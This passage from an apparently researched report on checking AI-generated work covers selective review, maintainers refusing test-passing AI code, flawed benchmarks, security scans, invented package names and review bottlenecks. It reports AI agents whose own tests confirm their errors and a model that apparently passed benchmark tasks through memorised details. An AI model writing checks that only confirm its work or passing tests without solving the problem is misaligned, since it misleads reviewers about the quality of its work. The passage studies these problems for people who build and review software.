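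In selective review, people check only the answers most likely to be wrong. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, another paper by a single independent researcher, calculates the minimum share of output that any such method must hold back for review. If a tool's error rate is μ and the limit for unchecked output is α, that minimum is (μ − α)/(1 − α), even if confidence scores rank every answer perfectly. Ahuja's tools with citations and confidence scores had an average error rate of 5.2%, so the minimum for a 1% limit is about 4%. Ahuja measured a share of 49%. Most of that is due to confidence scores that rank errors poorly, so better scores could reduce it a great deal.

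Thresholds can fail badly on new material. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and reused them unchanged on another, errors exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. These were hard tests, because the models were wrong far more often than the limit allowed on all the new datasets. Even so, a bank that sets a threshold on fund documents should test it again before using it for loan agreements.

Selective review makes sense when the firm can tolerate a small rate of errors and has tested the threshold on separate cases of the same kind, where it kept errors within the limit. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for US auditors, similarly justifies some uncertainty by weighing the cost and time of examining all the data against the consequences of a wrong conclusion.

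*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking answers for review by how likely an error is, how much harm it would do, whether the reviewer could fix it and how long the review would take. A slightly doubtful management fee may deserve attention before a very doubtful postcode. In the paper's test, this ranking and one based on likelihood of error alone were nearly tied on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. The broader ranking did better on another measure, but that result depended on assumptions about which kinds of error a reviewer could fix.

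AI can also screen output before people see it. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) screened mathematical solutions, and their main concern was to avoid rejecting valid ones. They had one AI step propose specific errors and another judge whether each error was real and serious. With at most 5% of valid solutions rejected, this cut the number of invalid solutions that experts had to review by 46% on average compared with having the AI vote on whole solutions. Asking about a specific possible error may work better than the general self-check that Ahuja tried. A bank would usually need to limit how many wrong figures get through, rather than how many correct ones are rejected, so the method would need new tests there.

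A firm can also check what the AI flags and then review some of the rest in the ordinary way. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this combination for food assistance payments in 27 US jurisdictions. The ordinary review could correct kinds of error that the AI couldn't detect. If each ordinary check succeeded 80% of the time, both the combination and ordinary review alone could bring every jurisdiction's error rate below the target, but ordinary review alone typically cost 2.8 times as much. For financial documents, the ordinary review could cover a random sample of the answers above the confidence threshold, where confidently wrong figures would otherwise go unnoticed.

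## Code that passed its tests and was refused by maintainers

An AI coding agent's work often has to pass a software team's automated tests before anyone reads it. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that experienced developers would refuse roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed such tests.

### What each kind of test finds

Suppose a shop gives 10% off orders of £500 or more. It asks an AI system for a function that calculates the price, and gets this Python code:

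```python
def price_to_pay(total):
    if total > 500:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

The symbol `>` means "more than", so a customer whose order comes to exactly £500 pays £500 instead of £450. The code should have used `>=`, which means "at least". Programmers call this a boundary error.

| Check | How it works | Does it find the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Runs one function on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones | Only if someone tests exactly £500 |
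| Regression test | Reruns older tests after a change, in case something has stopped working | Only if an older test covers £500 |
| Property-based test | Tries many random inputs against a general rule | Only with the right rule and an input of exactly £500 |
| Mutation test | Alters the code slightly and reruns the tests to see whether any fail | No, but it can show that no test covers £500 |
| Static analysis | Examines the code without running it | No, because both symbols are valid |
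| Trial in a staging environment | Runs the whole system on a private copy of the live one | Only if a trial order comes to exactly £500 and someone checks the bill |

Two unit tests, one for £400 and one for £600, would run every line of this function and pass. A report of 100% test coverage would be true, but the error would still be there.

A property-based test needs a well-chosen rule. "Nobody pays more than the order total" would miss the error, because the faulty code also satisfies it. "Orders of £500 or more cost 90% of the total" would expose the error, but only if the test tries exactly £500. A test that picks 1,000 random amounts between £0 and £1,000, to the penny, has about a 1% chance of doing that, so the tester should set it to try amounts close to the threshold. A plausible rule can also be wrong. "A larger order never costs less than a smaller one" would raise a false alarm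 on correct code, because an order of £499 costs £499 and an order of £500 costs £450.

A mutation test might change `>` to `>=`. The tests for £400 and £600 would still pass, which shows that no test covers the boundary. The mutation test can't show that the altered version is the correct one here, so someone has to look up the shop's rule.

Static analysis and staging are better at finding other errors. Static analysis could find a misspelt variable name, for example. Staging could reveal an error that no test of this function alone would find, such as the checkout page also taking off 10%, so that customers get the discount twice.

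### When the AI writes the tests too

Suppose the AI system misread the shop's rule as "more than £500". It might then write a test that requires an order of exactly £500 to cost £500. The test would check the right amount against the wrong price, and the code would pass. Mutation testing would not catch the error either, because changing `>` to `>=` would make the test fail, which counts as a good result in mutation testing.

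The error in this test has the same cause as the error in the code, so the test is not an independent check. The expected result has to come from the shop's written rule or from someone who knows it. It is safest to write down a few expected results before the AI starts, when nobody can copy them from its code.

Many AI-written tests barely check the code's results. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, analysed 86,156 changes that five coding agents had made to test files in open-source projects, and found that explicit checks on the result were weak or missing in 80.2% of the changes. Banik classified the tests by the form of their code, so the figure doesn't show how many errors they would miss. A test without an explicit check can still reveal a crash.

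Running a new test on the old code is a quick way to see whether it checks the change. A test for a bug fix should fail before the fix and pass afterwards. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes that coding agents wrote to make software faster. In 17 of 28 merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code. This is partly expected, since a speed improvement shouldn't change a program's results, but it means that the tests were no evidence of greater speed. When the researchers measured 30 merged fixes themselves, 18 met their standard for a real improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made things worse.

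Running tests on the old code would not expose the misread discount rule. Before the discount, a £600 order cost £600, so the test that expects £540 would fail on the old code and pass on the new, as it should.

### Four maintainers and 296 AI-written changes

METR took its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An AI agent receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and has to write a fix. An automated grader then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen, some for the problem and some for the rest of the project.

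In a real project, the fix would arrive as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the shared code. METR recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They judged 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the 500 problems. Based on METR's breakdown, 265 of these appear to have passed the automated tests and the other 31 appear to have failed.

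The changes came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each change, and asked them to review as usual, with two exceptions. They could not run the project's usual automatic checks because the code was an old version, and they had to overlook missing tests because nobody had asked the agents to write any. This made the standard more lenient than in a smaller study by METR (2025), which counted inadequate tests and missing documentation as reasons not to merge.

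The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written pull requests that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 32 of them (about 68%). Many of the refusals must have been close decisions about final details, on which reviewers can reasonably disagree, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being ready.

METR used the 68% as a baseline. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score was 50% (34 divided by 68). Without this adjustment, models would have lost marks for refusals that good human work also receives.

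The maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 35 percentage points below the test pass rate before the adjustment and 24 points below it afterwards. These gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Maintainers therefore refused about 60% of the changes that passed, or just over 40% after adjusting for the baseline. METR describes the adjusted result as roughly half.

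The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human changes. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere between 55% and 81%, and METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which were already part of their projects. If so, 68% is too high and the adjustment is too small. But even with a baseline of 55%, the average gap would be about 16 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on the exact figure. The gap also appeared in all three projects.

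### Why the maintainers refused working code

For each refusal, the maintainer gave a main reason:

- The change did not properly solve the problem, or had bugs of its own.
- It broke other code in the project.
- The code was of poor quality, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's standards.

Only the first two are errors that the tests missed. Such errors also occur outside METR's sample. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites an audit of 30 leading agents on SWE-bench in which about one in five "solved" problems had a wrong solution that passed because the tests were weak.

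Code can also be refused for poor quality, which the tests did not measure. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C++ project where the task was to send every warning message through one new function. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the screen. Users would see the same text either way, but if a developer later changed the function to save warnings in a file, the file would contain only the first line of each message. The maintainer who set the task treated this as a reason to refuse the change.

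Maintainers' reasons for refusing code varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would once have failed the tests had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

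METR's study is good evidence that models' code passed tests more often than it satisfied maintainers, but poor evidence that this gap was growing. Test results improved faster than maintainer approval by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed.

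METR does not claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work. Each agent had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas human developers usually revise after a review. METR thinks that better instructions might solve many of the quality problems. However, the refusals were not mainly about finishing touches. Even when METR counted a change as acceptable if the maintainer thought it more than 80% ready, the scores were still roughly half the test results.

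### Evidence on newer models

The newest model in METR's study dates from September 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with models from late 2026, but several newer evaluations include criteria other than passing a project's own tests.

FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. According to Lu and colleagues, maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and listed what would make them accept or refuse a solution. A solution that fails on any essential point, known as a blocker, scores zero. Otherwise its score depends on how many of the other criteria it meets. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Gemini 4 Argon 26.3%. These scores are not acceptance rates, because a solution can lose marks without having a blocker. The share of solutions without blockers must therefore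 be at least as high as the score.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) used a similar design with 100 tasks by practising engineers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, but on 80 of the tasks no model earned full marks in all five attempts. Pigott chose tasks that were difficult for current models, so the models would probably do better on a company's routine work. Still, the results show that one good solution from an agent is weak evidence about the quality of its next one.

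Some defects get past maintainers as well. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 merged changes that had caused a problem someone later had to fix, after a median of 88 days. In one case, a change made pytest identify a self-contained Python installation by looking for a standard marker file. The widely used conda system did not create that file, so pytest began running tests belonging to other people's packages.

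Patel and colleagues gave eleven AI models the original tasks without mentioning the later problems. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but they both completed the task and avoided the later defect in only 14.8%. The best model, Claude Opus 5, did both in 24.5%. The researchers chose only tasks on which the human developer had made the mistake, so the original developers would score zero on the same measure, and the results don't show that the models are worse than people.

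Most of the difficulty was in noticing the defect. Five of the models fixed it 91.2% of the time on average when the researchers described it to them. The researchers then tried asking for more foresight, and the table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.

| What the model had to do | Completed the task | Completed it and avoided the later defect |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | 77.8% | 24.5% |
| Also consider unstated edge cases | 75.5% | 32.5% |
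| Also review its own change afterwards | 68.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 64.6% | 35.8% |

Self-review helped the model avoid more of the later defects, but it also broke some working solutions. When its instructions mentioned edge cases, the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 passed slightly more of the tests for later defects, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 59.9% to 44.8%. As a result, the share it completed while also avoiding the later defect fell from 17.0% to 13.7%. A team that asks an agent to review its own code should rerun all the tests afterwards, including those the code had already passed.

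Records from real projects show a smaller difference between agents and people. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by coding agents and compared them with human ones in the same projects. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of the agents' changes would. Little at the time of merging indicated which changes would need a fix, so these projects could not have relied on picking out the risky ones in advance.

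### Tests that reject correct code

A test can also reject code that works. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool show the data types that programmers had written in their code. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, but the task never mentioned that name. A program that drew the diagrams correctly would fail if its author had chosen another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had requested. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two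 other faults that the original developer had repaired at the same time.

METR's maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one problem. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that were difficult for its model, and flawed tests would be more common among those. The flaws it found affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A flawed test can also reject solutions that are in fact wrong.

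OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark are broken too. Its automated analysis identified 200 faulty tasks out of 731, and human engineers identified 249. The engineers were also more than twice as likely as the automated analysis to name tests that checked too little as the most common fault in a task.

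The best models nevertheless passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests could explain some of these passes. Memorization may explain others, because models train on public code that can include the answers. In its earlier audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a setting called `edit_only`, which the tests required but the task did not, and attributed it to a later version of the software.

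A test that is too strict wastes time and can make code worse, because an agent may rewrite a sound solution to satisfy it. The remedy is to check the tests against solutions known to be right or wrong. FrontierCode's task writers had to try to pass their tests with a wrong solution, as a lazy programmer might, then write a valid solution that differed from the expected one and see whether it failed. For the discount function, a developer could write one version that uses `>=` and another that first checks whether the total is below £500. Both are correct and should pass. A version with `>` is a seeded error and should fail.

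### Checks for security

A program can do everything its users ask and still let an attacker in. Suppose the shop adds vouchers, and the AI system writes a program that looks up each one by pasting whatever the customer types into a database command. The test with the voucher SPRING10 passes, but an attacker may be able to read other customers' details by typing part of a database command into the voucher box. This weakness, called SQL injection, is decades old, and a scanner can recognise the pattern without running the program.

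| Check | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security scan of the code | Known dangerous patterns, such as SQL injection | Mistakes about who may see or do what |
| Scan for secrets | Passwords and access keys in the code | Secrets in an unfamiliar format |
| Check of settings | Unsafe defaults, such as a storage folder open to the public | Settings that someone changes later |
| Check of outside packages | Versions with publicly known weaknesses | Malicious packages that nobody has reported yet |

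If a scan finds an access key in the code, the owner has to cancel the key and create a new one, because version control keeps earlier copies of the code that still contain it.

Permission mistakes need their own test. If a customer's order appears at a web address ending in 1042, changing the number to 1043 should not reveal someone else's order. Code with this flaw may contain no suspicious pattern, but a tester can find the flaw by creating two customer accounts and trying to open one customer's order from the other's account.

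Two studies from 2025 found that much of the working code written by language models was insecure. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked models to write the server side of web applications, and were able to break into about half of the programs that worked. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents 200 requests for new features in real projects. With Claude 4 Sonnet, 61% of the solutions worked, but only 10.5% both worked and were secure. These requests had all led human programmers to write vulnerable code, so the rate of insecure code should be lower on ordinary tasks. Both studies predate the models of late 2026, so the rates may have changed, but passing ordinary functional tests is still weak evidence that a program is secure.

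### Packages that do not exist

Programmers usually use packages, which are ready-made software that they download from public collections. AI systems sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models were invented.

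An invented package name usually causes only an error message, but an attacker may notice the name and publish a harmful package under it. Many of the names are predictable. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated the prompts that had produced invented packages, 43% of the names came up in all ten repeats.

That study tested models released in 2024 or earlier. Current models may invent fewer packages, just as the newest models hardly ever invent academic references. Even a low rate is still a risk when agents install packages without asking, because one harmful package can be enough to cause damage.

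A package can exist and still be an attacker's, so the reviewer has to establish that it is the intended one. The reviewer can start with the official documentation of the software that the package is supposed to work with, which should give the exact name, and then check who publishes the package, how long it has existed and whether it links to a source-code project with a real history. A package that appeared last week under a name the AI suggested deserves suspicion. A legitimate package's name can also differ from the name used to import it. Python code that contains `import yaml`, for instance, normally relies on a package called PyYAML, so a reviewer who searches only for the imported name may approve the wrong package.

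Once the reviewer has approved a package, the team can record its exact version and file fingerprint so that later installations use the same file. The review and recording have to happen before anyone installs the package, because installation alone can run an attacker's code. An agent that is free to install packages may have done so before the reviewer sees the pull request.

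## A software company that doubled its output: what happened to code review

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized company that sells a customer support platform to other businesses set its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month. It paid for AI coding tools and put no limit on their use. It reached the goal in the tenth month, but the number of people reviewing code grew by only 50%.

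*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

### How the study estimated the effect of AI

Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not explain all of the increase, because the goal itself put pressure on everyone. To estimate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then adjusted for the change over the same months among other developers whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a developer's output rises by 30% after they start using AI while the other developers' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect of AI is about 18%, because 1.30 divided by 1.10 is 1.18.

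In the authors' preferred version of this comparison, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, to 1.46 times the earlier level by April 2026. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at the same time, so the study can't show how much of it came from AI.

The study also cannot prove that AI caused the whole 1.46-fold increase, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Someone who took up AI may have decided to work harder in the same month, and productive developers may use AI more because they have more to do. Other methods of estimating the average effect of adoption gave results from 14% to 42%, and the lowest were not statistically significant.

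The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have met the goal by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in output. The additional code is not necessarily useful, however.

The comparison between developers also doesn't cover code review, because automated review reached everyone at about the same time and left no unaffected group to compare with. The review figures below therefore describe one company before and after, and other changes there may have contributed to the differences.

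### Twice as many changes per reviewer

The company handled 3.1 times as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025, with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The percentages don't show how much the total grew. The table converts them to counts, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025 and assuming the percentages apply to the same two periods.

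| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed far more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer still commented in only about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. Approvals without comment stayed at about half of all pull requests because the total had also grown so much.

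An approval without comments doesn't show what the reviewer checked. The reviewer may still have read the code, since a small, correct change may need no comment.

Thorough reviews also became slower. Before output increased, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The same measure for all pull requests recovered because more of them skipped this kind of review, and the company had begun to let AI approve some automatically.

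### Reverts and later fixes

Despite thinner human review, the quality measures in the study did not worsen. One measure, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change), fell slightly. Reverts per developer rose, but by less than the number of pull requests did.

To measure whether developers soon had to fix their own work, He and colleagues also checked whether the author of each pull request merged after June 2025 opened a bug fix in the same repository (a project's shared store of code) within seven days. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written.

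Developers who use AI heavily open more pull requests of every kind, so the extra fixing does not necessarily mean the code is worse. As a placebo comparison, the researchers checked whether the author opened a pull request for a new feature, which defects should not affect. This also happened more often after AI-written changes, by 4.8 points. When the researchers compared the two outcomes directly, they found only 0.3 points of extra fixing (p = 0.78). If AI-written code needed no extra fixing, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 78% of the time.

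The result provides no evidence of extra fixing, but it doesn't rule it out. A p-value of 0.78 for a difference of 0.3 points implies a margin of error of about two points either way. The test also counts only fixes by the same author. Extending it to 14 days made little difference, but the defects that Patel and colleagues collected went unfixed for a median of 88 days.

A more basic limitation is that the test compares AI-written changes with other changes, when people were about equally likely to review both. If thinner review let more defects through in all kinds of code, the difference between the two groups could still be close to zero.

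### Did automated review replace human review safely?

These results could mean that AI reviewers caught what people no longer had time to look for, or that more defects got through and the study did not measure the harm. He et al. conclude only that they found no sudden drop in quality, and acknowledge that their measures miss outages, many defects and code that is hard to maintain.

At the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer made an estimated 2.6 times as many bug fixes as without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been fixing new ones. The researchers had no data from the company's bug tracker that could show which.

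Research on AI reviewers gives the optimistic reading some support. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes from open-source projects, each with a known bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the changes were merged and missed the other half. In its top five comments, the best model, Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Its average across the two groups was 71.9%, up from 47.7% for a model released about five months earlier.

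Human reviewers found half of the bugs, and the AI would have caught 64.2% of the rest, bringing the total to 82.1%. The 50% figure for people alone comes from how the researchers chose the bugs, so it doesn't show that AI reviewers are better than people.

AI reviewers performed up to 25.5% worse on private code from a large company than on the open-source projects. Only 23% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. The company in He and colleagues' study also has private code, so AI reviewers may do worse there than the open-source results suggest.

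Deciding on its own what to merge is a harder test for an AI reviewer. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 AI-written fixes for Django, a tool for building websites. All the fixes had passed the project's usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong fixes, depending on the model and the effort level the researchers set. They rejected few correct fixes. Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort accepted 25 of the 55 wrong fixes and rejected two of the 35 correct ones.

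Such a reviewer is still useful. If one in six fixes is wrong, about 83% are correct before review, compared with about 91% of those Opus accepts. The acceptance rates may also make the models look worse than they are, because for 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the stricter tests may have required something nobody had asked for. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI reviewers to approve code.

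The two studies measure different things. In Yang and colleagues' test, Opus 5 made about six comments per change and got credit if one of the first five named the bug. Someone would still have to read the comments and decide which mattered. An AI reviewer that names 72% of bugs therefore wouldn't necessarily block 72% of faulty changes on its own.

To tell the two readings apart, the company would need to spend months recording how it reviewed each change and tracing later outages, security flaws and customer complaints back to the change that caused them. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and found that people reverted changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human changes, but reverted those by another agent, Devin, about 1.3 times as often as human changes.

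If the company sends its riskiest changes to people, human review will look worse than it is, even with longer records. A fairer test would have people thoroughly review a random sample of AI-approved changes without seeing the AI's verdict. If they found no serious defects in 300 changes, the audit rule in the case on financial documents would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of AI-approved changes had a serious defect that people could find.

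### Review of AI-written code in open-source projects

Studies show that thin review is also common on GitHub, the largest site for open-source code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents. About 61% received no review, and AI alone reviewed 59% of the rest. People helped review only about 16% of the total.

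However, this doesn't clearly show that people neglect AI-written code in particular. In repositories with both kinds of pull request, 29% of the AI-written ones went unreviewed, compared with 35% of the human-written ones. By Duma and colleagues' counts, people took part in reviewing about 30% of each kind. Their comments differed more clearly. About a quarter of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix an error, compared with less than 2% on human-written changes. Counting human comments can therefore overstate how much people evaluated the code.

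*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions that people made but only 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. Adoption is only a rough measure of usefulness, because a developer can ignore a good suggestion.

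Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) tried to measure usefulness more directly in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*. They looked at 98 abandoned pull requests that only AI had reviewed, and counted comments that mentioned serious matters such as crashes, security flaws or poor design. In 60.2% of these pull requests, such comments made up no more than 30% of the total. The method relied on keywords, so it may have missed useful comments that used other words.

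The same study found that developers merged 45.2% of pull requests reviewed only by AI and 68.4% of those reviewed only by humans. This doesn't show that AI comments caused the lower merge rate, because people may not bother to review a change they don't want. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites research in which only 35.7% of rejected pull requests by AI agents were clear failures by the agent.

An AI reviewer can add to people's work by attracting more submissions. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer after its release in 2025. At first, maintainers received many more pull requests and had more to review. Human contributions later declined, but those from automated accounts, most of which follow fixed rules, stayed higher. Human-written changes went through review faster than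 before, while automated ones took longer.

Surveys also suggest that review has become a bottleneck. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), 77.8% of 239 practitioners said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Sonar, which sells software for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers for a 2026 report. Only 48% said they always check AI-written code before committing it (saving it to the project's history), and 38% said reviewing it takes more effort than reviewing colleagues' code. Sonar's figures are based on developers' own accounts, and the company benefits if checking looks inadequate. They also don't show how much code went unchecked or how many errors resulted.

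### Ways to protect reviewers' time

The simplest option is to make each change smaller. In Yang and colleagues' test, AI reviewers were less likely to find the bug in larger changes and in those that mixed several kinds of work, such as code, tests and settings. Earlier research they cite found that human reviewers also make fewer useful comments on large changes. A team could ask developers to submit a redesign of the checkout page separately from a change to how it calculates tax. But splitting changes raises the number of pull requests, so a company that counts them as productivity will reward splitting whether or not it helps the reviewer.

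A team can also vary the depth of review with the risk of the change. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) suggests that a high-risk change may need several kinds of test, a review by the team that owns the code and a trial release to a few users, while a change to documentation needs much less. This lets reviewers spend their time where an error would do the most harm.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta has tried on a large scale to decide which code changes can skip human review. The system excludes sensitive code, such as code covered by US financial reporting law. A statistical model then estimates how likely each remaining change is to cause an incident. Normally, only the 5% of human-written changes with the lowest estimated risk qualify, but the cutoff rises to 50% for some automated tasks with a good safety record.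 An AI reviewer reads each change that qualifies and sends it to a person if it finds any sign of risk. Some conversions that follow fixed rules skip these checks because Meta has already approved the rules.

The system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes. Developers reverted these changes a third as often as other changes, and the changes caused production incidents one fiftieth as often. Since Meta selected them for their low risk, they should have caused fewer problems with or without human review. The figures show that the system was good at choosing safe changes, but not that skipping human review was harmless. Meta could measure the effect of skipping it by sending a random share of the qualifying changes to human reviewers.

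A third option is to have AI review each change before a person does. The reviewer should preferably be a different model from the one that wrote the change, because a model's review of its own code is not an independent check. Even so, the same agent wrote and reviewed the code in 94% of the conversations where Zhong and colleagues found AI reviewing AI-written code.

The case for reviewing code with a different model from the one that wrote it rests more on reasoning than on direct evidence. Yang and colleagues found that combining three reviews from one model caught an average of 3.5 more bugs per 100 than a single review did, while combining three from different models caught 2.5 more. Either approach cost about 3.5 times as much as a single review. The test did not compare reviewers that had written the code with reviewers that had not.

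Different models can also make the same mistake if they rely on the same misleading information. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, every model approved a faulty condition because the code author's description and a comment in the code both described what the condition was supposed to do. A team could reduce this risk by giving the AI reviewer the original request and withholding the code author's description until the reviewer has finished a first review. The team could also tell the reviewer to run the code, which the models in the test rarely did.

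Limiting how many pull requests each author can have open at once prevents a backlog from growing indefinitely. Suppose ten developers each submit six pull requests a week, and their team can review 40 properly. The backlog grows by 20 a week and reaches 80 after four weeks. With a limit of three open pull requests per author, it can never exceed 30. Developers who reach the limit have a reason to review a colleague's work, although the limit doesn't create more reviewing time. Authors may also respond by putting more into each pull request, so the limit works best alongside a limit on pull request size. Meta similarly limits its automated tasks to between 10 and 2,000 changes a day, depending on the task.

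Finally, a team can name a person to answer for each merge. The practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' survey wanted to know who would look after AI-written code after it was merged, and they wanted evidence beyond passing automated tests, which can miss the problems described in the previous case. The named person should be able to explain what the change does, say who or what checked it, and refuse it if necessary. This doesn't have to send every change through a few experienced engineers, as senior sign-off does in the next case. But the company also has to limit how many merges one person answers for, because naming someone will achieve little if they have 30 other changes to approve that day.

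## Amazon's 2026 outages: acting on an AI tool's operational advice

Engineers also ask AI tools how to run live systems, for example which setting to change or whether it is safe to restart a service. They can act on the answer within seconds, without writing code for a colleague to review. Amazon says such advice contributed to one of several incidents on its shopping site in early March 2026.

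### The March outages

On Thursday, March 5, Amazon's customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment". The site had other outages the same week.

The dispute is about AI's part in the outages. The Financial Times counted four serious incidents and saw two versions of a document for a meeting about them. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes.

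Amazon replied that the incidents were unrelated and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It added that the Financial Times had corrected some of its original claims.

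Amazon did not say which incident involved the wiki, although the headline on Roytburg's article links the wiki to the site's crash. Business Insider obtained internal documents about two of the incidents, and NDTV summarises the documents.

| | What customers saw | Reported cause | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Wrong delivery times at checkout | Partly Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant | 120,000 orders |
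| March 5 | No checkout, prices or account pages | A change that skipped the formal documentation and approval process | 6.3 million orders |
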